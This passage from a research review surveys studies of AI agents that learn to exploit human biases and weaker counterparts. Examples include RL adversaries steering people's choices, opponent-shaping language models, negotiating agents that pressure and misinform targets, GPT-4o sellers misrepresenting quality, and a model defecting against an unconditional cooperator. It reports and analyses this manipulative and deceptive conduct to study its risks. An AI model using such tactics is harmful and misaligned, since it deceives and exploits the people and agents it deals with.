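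In the second stage, the researchers freeze the learner model and train a reinforcement learner, which they call the adversary, against it. Each round, the adversary chooses what the simulated person will earn or see, the simulated person responds, and the adversary receives a reward if the response serves its objective. The adversary learns to maximise its reward over the whole task, so it can give up reward now to get more later.

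When the adversary plays against a real person, the learner model keeps running but no longer chooses actions. It takes the person's actions as input, and the adversary usually uses the model's internal state to predict what the person is likely to do next. Nobody has to specify a bias, because the adversary exploits whatever regularities the model has learned. The researchers find out what those were by watching the adversary play.

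### Steering people between equal options

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent for every smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, and the person saw only the result for the square they chose. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game. Its objective was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

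Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated people. Differences between the two human groups may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that an adversary pushes people into situations that the model's fitting data don't cover, where its predictions are poor.

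The adversary relied mostly on "burning" the other square's rewards, which meant placing them in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square. It usually began with a run of rewards on the target, then started burning the other square's rewards once the person had settled on the target. After that, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person there and saved rewards for later. If the person strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a few rounds. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after trying the other square without reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square in the next round.

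### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second task tested whether people can hold back a habitual response. In 350 quick trials, they had to press a key for a common symbol and do nothing for a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The adversary controlled only the order of the symbols. It received no data on how each person was doing, so it could rely only on general human tendencies.

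The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order of the symbols was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people make more errors, but not all of them, because a cluster would have made people more careful. The difference of about two errors in 350 trials is small, but it is evidence that an adversary can exploit a common weakness without any memory of the individual.

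The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. To break even, the investor needed a third of that amount back.

The data used to fit the learner model came from 232 people who played against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. Each investment was tripled and the trustee repaid half of that on average, so each unit invested returned an average of 1.5, regardless of earlier rounds. The most profitable policy was therefore to invest everything every time. People instead tended to invest more after a generous repayment and less after a stingy one, which an adversary could exploit.

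Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries on this model. One was tested on 209 people and received a reward equal to its own earnings. It made high repayments in the early rounds, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. It earned significantly more than the random trustee.

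The other adversary received a single reward at the end, which was larger the closer the two players' total earnings were. It also began by building trust, but then repaid in proportion to the investment. For an investment of 10 units it returned about 30%, which left both players with roughly 20. Among the 155 people who played against it, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary.

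The profit-seeking adversary comes closest to an agent that learns to exploit others without being told to. Its reward wasn't based on trust or on steering anyone, and a company might well give a sales agent the same objective. But the adversary also had an accurate model of its counterpart and practically unlimited practice games.

### Adversaries that met the wrong learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-square task on simulated Q-learners, with no information about what kind of learner they were. It steered actual Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time. They then swapped the two adversaries. The table gives the percentage of target choices, and all four figures come from games against fitted networks, not live players. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* confirms this for the swapped pairs.

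| Adversary trained on | Playing a model of people | Playing a model of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4 | 55.2 |
| Q-learners | 58.1 | 73.8 |

Measured from the 50% that indicates no effect, the adversary trained on people had only about a fifth of the specialist's effect on Q-learners. The one trained on Q-learners had a bit less than a third of the specialist's effect on simulated people. The two had learned different tactics. Against Q-learners, a few early rewards on the target and none on the other square were enough to keep the target's estimated value higher for half the game, and the adversary left most of the burning until late.

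Simpler forms of exploitation may transfer better to new counterparts. An agent that offers a small-sample learner the same risky deal every round loses little if it misjudges how many rounds the learner recalls. The adversaries here timed individual rewards, which works only if the agent can predict the counterpart's next choice. An agent tuned to exploit people could therefore look almost harmless when tested against a standard Q-learner.

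### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-square task came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The contest aimed to compare how well people can be influenced by "choice architects", who rely on psychological rules of thumb, and "choice engineers", who rely on mathematical models. Entrants had to place 25 rewards on each option over 100 rounds to draw people to the target option. In the static track, they fixed the schedule in advance, choosing from about $6 \times 10^{46}$ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed rewards based on the person's earlier choices.

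Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the idea with simulated Q-learners, so their figures are not the competition's results. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) gave the results with people six years later and reported that choice engineering had been the most successful approach. The best schedule used a psychological model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration). It did significantly better than schedules built on Q-learning or on intuition alone, according to a university press release carried in Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*.

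That ranking must refer to the static track, because an entry in the dynamic track beat every schedule in both tracks. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this entry, called RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". At first, every second click on the target earns a reward. This changes to every third click, and so on up to every fifth, so that a person who stays always has a new pattern to work out. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they come back. RaCaS places the other option's rewards in rounds when a committed person would probably click on the target, and leaves any remaining ones for the end.

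The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. The program used no mathematical model of learning and was not trained. Two doctoral students wrote it after colleagues testing the students' static schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic, as one of the students recounts in *Behind RaCaS*. The best of those static schedules, also designed by intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the CATIE schedule, which won the static track. So the CATIE schedule's advantage over the best intuitive one was small at most.

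The table sorts out which figures belong to which study.

| Source | Player | Schedule | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Loewenstein | Simulated Q-learner | Static, target's rewards first and the other's last | 55% |
| | Simulated Q-learner | Static, tuned to Q-learning | 64% |
| | Simulated Q-learner | Static, tuned to CATIE | 53% |
| | Simulated Q-learner | Dynamic, tuned to Q-learning | 70% |
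| | Simulated Q-learner | Dynamic, tuned to CATIE | 52% |
| *Behind RaCaS* | People | Static, designed by intuition | About 64% |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues | People | Dynamic, RaCaS | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | People | Trained adversary, not a competition entry | 70% |

The schedules tuned to the wrong model did worse than a crude rule of thumb, which is consistent with the results for the swapped adversaries. In the table, the trained adversary's 70% is 20 percentage points higher than the result with no steering, but only about 6 points higher than the result with a good fixed schedule. A hand-written program did as well as the trained adversary.

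People facing RaCaS earned about 25 rewards on average, the same as someone clicking at random would earn under any schedule, but fewer than the 29 or 30 or so earned by people facing the other entries. Within the RaCaS group, people who split their choices most evenly earned 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else.

### A learner in Player 2's seat

People designed the competition entries, and researchers gave the adversaries a model to practise on. An agent in an ordinary repeated game may have neither kind of help. The Rare Disasters game is useful for working out what such an agent would need, because Player 2 must give something up before it can profit from Player 1's bias. A brief search in December 2026 found no published simulation with a learning algorithm playing as Player 2, so the figures below are original calculations.

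Suppose Player 2 gets the following payoffs. The 5 is from the experiment, and the other numbers are invented but keep the experiment's order.

| | Player 1 plays IN | Player 1 plays OUT |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays LEFT | 5 | −7 |
| Player 2 plays RIGHT | 7 | −5 |

LEFT always costs Player 2 two points, and Player 1's entry is always worth 12. To start simply, suppose Player 1 reacts only to the previous round, and enters 75% of the time after LEFT and 25% after RIGHT. Player 2's average payoff then depends on its last two choices:

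| Player 2's previous choice | LEFT now | RIGHT now |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 2 | 4 |
| RIGHT | −4 | −2 |

In both rows, RIGHT is better than LEFT for Player 2 by 2. Yet Player 2 earns 2 a round by always playing LEFT and loses 2 a round by always playing RIGHT.

A short-sighted learner would never find this out. An example is a Q-learner that has no term for future rewards but also learns from the points its other action would have earned, as the players in the experiment could. In every round, RIGHT earns exactly 2 points more than LEFT. If both estimates start at zero, the estimate for RIGHT is higher after one round and stays higher. Player 1 then mostly stays out.

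Now give the learner a weight of 0.9 on future rewards and let it keep separate estimates according to its own previous choice. With enough practice, the estimates approach these values:

| Player 2's previous choice | LEFT now | RIGHT now |
|---|---|---|
| LEFT | 20 | 16.6 |
| RIGHT | 14 | 10.6 |

The 20 is the value of earning 2 a round forever, $2/(1-0.9)$. Playing RIGHT after LEFT earns 4 immediately but leads to the bottom row, whose best value is 14, so it is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 14 = 16.6$. LEFT is now worth 3.4 more than RIGHT in both rows, and the learner settles on it.

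In general, if $c$ is the cost of LEFT, $g$ the value of an entry, and $p_L$ and $p_R$ Player 1's chances of entering after LEFT and after RIGHT, the bait is worth its price when

$$\delta\, g\,(p_L - p_R) > c,$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on future rewards. Here that means any $\delta$ above one third.

This far-sighted learner meets all three conditions for exploitation. First, its play depends on the bias, because against a Player 1 who knows the odds and always stays out, $p_L - p_R$ is zero and the learner would choose RIGHT. Second, it earns 2 a round instead of losing 5. Third, Player 1 loses 4.1 a round on average and would have lost nothing by staying out.

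### Memory, exploration and time

A learner without memory is short-sighted even when its settings put a high weight on the future. If it keeps a single estimate for each action, the future term adds the same amount to both estimates, so RIGHT stays 2 points ahead even at a weight of 0.9.

A system with no future term can also learn a delayed strategy if it tries each action for 20 rounds in a row and keeps the one with the higher average. LEFT then averages 1.7 and RIGHT −1.7, even counting the first round of each block, when Player 1 is still reacting to the old action. A company that tries two sales policies for a month each and adopts the more profitable one learns this way. To find out whether a system can learn delayed strategies, a tester has to check the period over which the system compares results, as well as the discount setting.

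Real players also respond more slowly than this Player 1. If Player 1 is instead a small-sample learner who recalls five past rounds, whether they enter depends on how often Player 2 has played LEFT over the whole game.

| Share of LEFT so far | Player 1 enters | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −5.0 |
| 50% | 35% | −1.8 |
| 80% | 61% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 59% | 0.1 |

The best fixed mix is about 82% LEFT. Adding some RIGHT means Player 2 doesn't have to provide the bait in those rounds, and it doesn't deter Player 1, because Player 1 has fewer disasters to remember.

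This counterpart is much harder to learn about. Suppose 100 rounds have passed, half of them LEFT. Playing LEFT once more instead of RIGHT raises Player 1's entry rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which earns Player 2 an extra 0.15 points a round. Player 2 loses 2 points immediately, however, and needs about 14 rounds to recover them. A learner with a weight of 0.9 on the future would value the later gains at only 1.2 points and choose RIGHT. At 0.99, it would value them at about 9 points in a long game and choose LEFT, if its memory included the share of LEFT so far and not just the last choice.

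Exploration also has to last longer. Many learners explore by taking a random action for one round and then returning to their usual one. A single LEFT changes this Player 1's entry rate too little to detect. The learner would have to keep playing LEFT for dozens of rounds, losing money at first, before it could distinguish the improvement from chance.

Even against the faster Player 1, a system that compared blocks would need about 20 rounds of each action to distinguish the actions by two standard errors, and the experiment lasted 60 rounds. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their two-square adversaries for up to 900,000 iterations, which is feasible with a simulation but not with one customer. But an agent that serves many customers can pool what it learns from them, and then it needs few rounds with any individual.

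The agent also needs to train against counterparts with weaknesses. Poker programs that train mainly against strong opponents approach an equilibrium strategy, which is safe but passes up the extra profit available from weak players. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) addresses this by giving a poker agent a way to take earlier hands into account and adding a varied pool of exploitable opponents to its training. A company that trains a sales agent on records of real customers may unintentionally supply such a pool.

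### Training that counts the other player's learning

The far-sighted learner discovers by trial and error that its actions change what the counterpart does. Researchers can also build this influence into the training method. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, in which the agent accounts for how the other player is about to learn.

Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_C$ for the numbers that determine how agent and counterpart play, and $V_A$ and $V_C$ for their expected total payoffs. A naive learner improves $V_A(\theta_A, \theta_C)$ as if $\theta_C$ were fixed. A LOLA agent improves

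$$V_A(\theta_A,\; \theta_C + \Delta\theta_C), \qquad \Delta\theta_C = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_C} V_C(\theta_A, \theta_C).$$

Here $\Delta\theta_C$ is the counterpart's next learning step, a small move in the direction that raises its own payoff, and $\eta$ is the step size. The direction depends on how the agent plays, so the agent can choose $\theta_A$ partly to change it. For example, if the agent cooperates only when the counterpart has just cooperated, the counterpart gets a higher payoff from cooperating, so its next step is towards cooperation.

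Foerster and colleagues tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a payoff of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 0 and its victim −3. Average payoffs per round were as follows:

| Agent | Counterpart | Agent's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
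| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

Two naive learners ended up defecting almost all the time. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The second-order agent assumed its counterpart was using LOLA and tried to shape how it learned, and both agents did slightly worse.

Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner, and LOLA did earn more than the naive learner it played. But the naive learner also did better than it would have against another naive learner. It did worse only in comparison with two LOLA agents playing each other, which reached an equal split.

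*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) showed that in many classes of games, a player has no incentive to learn short-sightedly if the opponents do.

The basic version of LOLA needs direct access to the parameters that determine the other player's strategy. Without that access, it has to estimate them from the other player's past moves, much as Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to human choices. Foerster and colleagues compared the two versions in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents with direct access learned to collect their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time. Naive learners took whatever coin was available.

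Researchers now call this approach opponent shaping, and later methods change what the agent assumes about the other player. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) builds directly on LOLA, and *LOQA* (2024), short for "Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness", treats the other player as a Q-learner. Agents trained with these methods shape the other player because their designers built that into the learning rule, so their success is not evidence that ordinary agents would do the same.

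The extortion experiment by Weis and colleagues is better evidence on that point. Their second agent had no such rule. Its counterpart adapted quickly enough within a single game that the agent's reward for that game included the effects of its pressure on the counterpart. Most learners that update their weights between games change too slowly for this. Language models can also adapt during a game, which makes them easier to shape and better able to shape others.

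## What language-model agents do to weaker or biased counterparts

When language-model agents bargain with each other in experiments, one often ends up with much more than the other. Few researchers have checked whether the winner exploited a bias. Some researchers trained or tuned an agent to profit from its counterpart. Those experiments can show that exploitation is possible, but they are weak evidence of what agents do by default. Others let unmodified models play each other, but the winner may simply have been better at the game.

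### Training one language model to shape another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended opponent shaping to language models, in a line of work that began with LOLA. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each round, each player received a prompt with the rules and the last moves, and replied with a single token for its move.

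The counterpart was a naive learner that adjusted its weights after each 20-round game to raise its own payoff. The agent, called the "shaper", played five of these games in a row before adjusting its weights, and its reward was the total from all five. It could therefore gain by giving up points early if that changed how the naive learner played later. The shaper's prompt also included a running tally of past moves, which let it track changes in the naive learner's play.

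After training, each pair played 100 games. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins show the same side and the other wins it if they differ. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Going straight is best if the other driver swerves and disastrous if neither does.

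The shaper's success in chicken differed in kind from its success in the other two games. In each pair of naive learners, one learned to go straight and earned about 3, while the other learned to swerve and earned about 1. A player who announced that it would always go straight could also earn 3 from a counterpart that made no mistakes, so the shaper got no more than its Stackelberg value, and its counterpart's swerving was a best response.

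In the other games, the single-round Stackelberg value is 1 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for matching pennies. The shaper earned far more than that only because the naive learner kept choosing badly. By the end of training in the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating with a shaper that almost always defected. The naive learner would have earned about 1 a round by defecting, and about 0 a round in matching pennies by choosing a side at random.

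To reach this point, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. It cut faster when the naive learner started out more cooperative, which is evidence that its play depended on the counterpart. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current game, and it did not become a shaper, so the extra information alone didn't produce the effect.

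The same training can help the counterpart. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners mostly settled for hares, with an average payoff of 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both hunted stags and earned 3.96.

The shaper exploited how the naive learner updated its weights, a weakness with no obvious human equivalent. It also needed a counterpart that kept retraining while they played. A deployed model with frozen weights isn't exposed to this, but a model whose owner regularly retrains it on its own transactions might be.

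### Searching for profit against a fixed target

In *Profit is the Red Team*, the agent improved against a fixed counterpart. The agent was GPT-5.2 with a strategy written into its prompt. An automated search generated variations of the prompt, played each one against the counterpart, kept the most profitable and repeated the process, with no instructions about which weakness to look for.

In the bargaining game, two players divided 100 units. Each needed 30 to break even, so any deal left a surplus of 40 to share. Each average in the table comes from 20 games.

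| Target | Agent's surplus before the search | Agent's surplus after | Target's surplus after | Target's surplus with added advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

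Before the search, the agent and the target split the surplus almost equally. Afterwards, every target did worse on average than if it had refused every deal. The agent profited least against GPT-5.2, but this overstates GPT-5.2's resistance, because it lost more in each deal it accepted than three of the other targets did. For the other five targets, the two sides' surpluses add up to 40, as they must if every game ends in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which implies that it agreed to 13 of the 20 deals and lost about 20 units in each.

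The search adapted the agent's play to each target, so the first condition for exploitation probably holds. Running each prompt against the other five targets would show how much of the strategy was specific to one model. Dezfouli and colleagues did a similar test by swapping their adversaries. The second and third conditions clearly hold.

The targets' weakness was mostly credulity. The agent tended to win by applying pressure and misinforming the target about its situation, and a little advice made these tactics much less effective. For the last column of the table, the researchers had each target model review its worst losses, write a short list of rules for itself, and face the same agent again with those rules in its prompt. The target's surplus rose by 8 to 32 units but stayed well below an even split. Neglect of rare events seems harder to correct, at least in people, who show it even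 when the odds are on the screen.

An agent can also learn to bargain for profit through changes to its weights. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model rewarded according to the economic result of each negotiation. During training it progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion, and by the end it extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It kept its advantage against stronger counterparts it had not met in training.

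By contrast, the adversaries of Dezfouli and colleagues lost most of their effect against an unfamiliar kind of learner. The negotiator may have transferred better because it learned general bargaining skill, or because language models share so many weaknesses that an agent trained against some models can exploit the rest.

### Stronger models bargaining with weaker ones

Untrained models also gain at each other's expense. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiations with over 30 models. The models divided items, bargained over treaties or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

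*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capable models increased the total value of deals and also extracted more from weaker counterparts. It places the point where fair play becomes exploitative within the range of current leading models. A larger reasoning budget did not reliably improve a model's results, and in highly competitive games, results did not improve steadily with capability either.

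"Exploitative" refers here to how the players divided the gains. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), compares each player's share with a fair benchmark. In the item and treaty games, this is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' payoffs from the deal and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are what they get without one. If two players share 40 and get nothing without a deal, the solution is 20 each. An agent that takes 28 has an above-fair share. It may have noticed that its counterpart gives in too easily, or it may make the same tough demand of everyone, and the index is the same in both cases.

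The two versions also leave some doubt about which games allow the most exploitation. The thesis found the strongest signs of it in the item and treaty games, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that treaty bargaining is more robust to capability gaps than the other two games.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in December 2025, with a budget of $100 per person. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person was equally likely to get Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20.

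At least some of this was better selling, unrelated to the buyer. When Opus represented the owner of a lab-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Each agent chose its asking price before it knew who would reply, so the $20 gap between the asking prices can't have been a response to a particular buyer's weakness.

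Another figure suggests exploitation more strongly but doesn't establish it. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from other Opus agents, but these averages cover different goods. The estimate for identical items implies a gap of about $2.45 between the two kinds of buyer, rather than $5.55. The remaining $3.10 could mean that Opus pressed Haiku harder than it pressed other buyers, or just that Haiku bought more valuable goods. Even the $2.45 might come from Haiku accepting offers that Opus made to everyone.

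The people Haiku represented mostly didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals an average rating of 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

The more capable model does not always come out ahead. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that, in supply-chain bargaining, a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of which side gained than its capability rank. The strongest influence was how patient the prompt told the agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the surplus. If one company's agent regularly beats another's, the cause may be an instruction in its prompt.

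### Anchoring and one-sided results

Some bargaining studies identify a specific bias, such as anchoring, the tendency to let the first number mentioned influence later judgements. A seller can profit from a buyer's anchoring by opening with a high price.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, examined both anchoring and unequal outcomes among six models. In the anchoring experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro haggled with copies of themselves in 100 simulated games. The seller's cost, $v_s$, was between 20 and 40, and the item's value to the buyer, $v_b$, was between 60 and 80. The researchers rescaled each price $p$ as

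$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p - v_s}{v_b - v_s},$$

so that 0 meant the seller's cost and 1 meant the buyer's value. The rank correlation between the rescaled opening price and the rescaled final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

These correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they appear, because both rescaled prices depend on the same cost and value and would move together even without anchoring. For example, if every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 45, the rescaled prices would have a correlation above 0.9, even though a constant opening price could not explain any difference between deals. This is a realistic concern because the models' opening prices clustered at round numbers, especially 50. A better test would be to choose opening prices at random and see whether final prices followed them.

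To study unequal outcomes, Ríos and colleagues had the models play each other. In one game, the seller's cost was always 40 and the buyer's value 60, and each model played 120 times in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both. In another game, where one player proposed how to divide a sum and the other could reject the split, Gemini kept 83.35 units on average against GPT-4.1 mini.

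These results don't establish that Gemini exploited GPT-4.1 mini's anchoring. The correlations come from Claude and Gemini playing copies of themselves, and the 83.35 comes from a different game. Gemini might equally well have made the same demands of every opponent, and GPT-4.1 mini might have been the most willing to accept them. If Gemini were exploiting anchoring, it should open more aggressively against models that anchor more.

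*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* comes closer to showing that the weaknesses exist. It covers auctions, markets and public goods games in which the researchers could calculate the Nash equilibrium. The language models conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchors and pressure. The comparison included rational and adversarial opponents, so the results concern what a capable opponent could gain, not whether a language model would discover these weaknesses by itself.

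### A trusting model among defectors

In *When Agents Lie*, a lone Llama 4 Maverick agent lost heavily to groups of GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 agents because it trusted their announcements. The payoffs can show whether the other models' play depended on Llama's trust.

The losses occurred in Diners, a game in which five players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders either a cheap or an expensive meal. The payoffs given in the paper fit a rule in which each player starts with 3 points, gains 5 for ordering the expensive meal and loses 1.2 for every expensive meal at the table, including their own. A player therefore always does better by ordering the expensive meal, but the players get 2 points each if they all order it and 3 each if none of them does.

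Under this rule, the averages of 2.37 for the GPT agents and 0.82 for Llama are possible only if the GPT agents ordered the expensive meal in practically every round and Llama ordered it in about 69% of rounds. In the group with four Claude agents, the averages were 2.62 and 0.02, which means the Claude agents also ordered it in practically every round and Llama ordered it in about 48%.

GPT agents also chose the expensive meal every round when they played only with each other, and both models did so in groups that mixed GPT and Claude. Llama lost points because of its trust, but the majority's orders did not depend on that trust, so the first condition for exploitation fails.

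The timing fits this explanation, since the gap appeared in the first round, before any player had results to learn from, and lasted all ten rounds. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's announcements. Its average fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents, probably because it was relying on more false announcements.

GPT-5.2 may have learned to take advantage of others in another game, the volunteer's dilemma, where at least one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke 10% of their announcements in the first round and between 33% and 38% by the fifth. The researchers suggest that the agents increasingly left volunteering to others as they saw who was willing to do it. If so, their play depended on a predictable tendency in their counterparts, but broken announcements are only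 indirect evidence of this.

Models can also cheat counterparts by exploiting missing information and weak rules rather than a bias. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace in which GPT-4o sellers knew the quality of their goods and GPT-4o buyers did not. Sellers misrepresented quality when buyer ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could back their claims with a deposit that they would lose if a claim proved false.

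### A language model facing an unconditional cooperator

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) came closest to testing whether a language model learns to exploit a player's habit during a game. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized reasoning model, without further training. The model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, earning 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 when both cooperated, 1 when both defected and 0 for cooperating alone. It saw the results of the previous ten rounds. The prompt stated that the opponent followed a fixed rule, but not which one.

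In one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. It earned 136 points and its opponent earned 21. If the model had cooperated throughout, each would have earned 90.

The researchers also estimated how likely the model was to defect at the end of its reasoning in each round. The table gives averages over 50 games per opponent.

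| Opponent's rule | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 60% | 98% |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the model's last move) | 55% | 73% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 63% | 93% |
| Cooperates at random, half the time | 75% | 93% |

Tit-for-tat is the most useful comparison because it behaves exactly like the unconditional cooperator until the model first defects, so the two opponents differ only in whether they retaliate. By the last ten rounds, the model was 25 percentage points more likely to defect against the unconditional cooperator than against tit-for-tat, as one would expect from an agent that exploits the lack of retaliation.

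But defection also rose against tit-for-tat, where it was a mistake, so part of the increase against the cooperator was probably a general drift towards defecting. Nor can the first defection in each game have been a response to the opponent's failure to retaliate, because the opponent had nothing to retaliate against yet.

The model's written reasoning provides more direct evidence. In round 14 of one game, it noted that the opponent had always cooperated whatever the model did. Within about five sentences, the estimated probability that the model would defect rose sharply. Across all the games, shifts in its belief about the opponent tended to precede shifts in its intended move, most strongly against the unconditional cooperator. The model therefore seems to have recognized that this opponent always cooperated and acted on it.

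The prompt instructed the model to consider what its opponent was likely to do and what would serve its own long-run interest. Nobody told it to exploit anyone, but this instruction gave it a reason to study the opponent.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that estimates which words a model's internal state tends towards at each point. Words such as "exploit" and "exploited" appeared more often in these estimates when the model played against the random player or the unconditional cooperator than when it played against one that always defected. In 74% of rounds, such words appeared in the estimates but not in the written reasoning. They may relate to avoiding exploitation as much as to exploiting the other player, but they suggest that a tester who reads only a model's written reasoning will miss some of what influences it.

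Models exploit an opponent's habit less reliably when it is harder to spot. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), language models playing rock-paper-scissors finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead of one scripted bot and 6.4 wins behind another. Newer models did better in the experiment by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, though they received a hint to study the opponent.

### Results that point the other way

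A model can understand its counterpart and still fail to profit. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports bargaining experiments in which agents mostly formed good models of the other side but did not use them to plan over several turns. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side influenced the outcome more. When only one side had information about the other, the informed side often got less in return for its concessions. Prompting agents with a template for proposing exchanges made their offers clearer but no more effective.

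This seems to conflict with the prisoner's dilemma results. The difference may be due to how much planning each game requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model only had to recognise that its opponent always cooperated and choose the move with the higher immediate payoff. In a negotiation, it would have had to make a concession and get something in return several turns later.

Language models can also be cautious traders. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared several leading models with 216 people and with statistical agents built for the task. The statistical agents extracted the most surplus by making aggressive proposals, many of which other players rejected. The language models made modest, concessionary offers that other language models usually accepted. They earned about as much as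 people, although people's offers reflected norms of fairness and were rejected more often.

Qian and colleagues measured these earnings within groups of the same kind of agent, so the result doesn't show how a language model would treat a counterpart with an obvious weakness. It does suggest the models weren't pressing for as much as they could get, since the statistical agents earned more under the same rules.

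Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues on theoretical grounds that capable agents will settle into stable play. Kang proves that an infinitely repeated game ends up near a Nash equilibrium, without special training, if all players update their beliefs about opponents from the history of play and, over time, choose something close to the best response to those beliefs. The theorem also requires that players' initial beliefs give some weight to what their opponents are really doing, and it excludes certain games, including rock-paper-scissors. When copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played each other in five repeated games, the results agreed with Kang's predictions.

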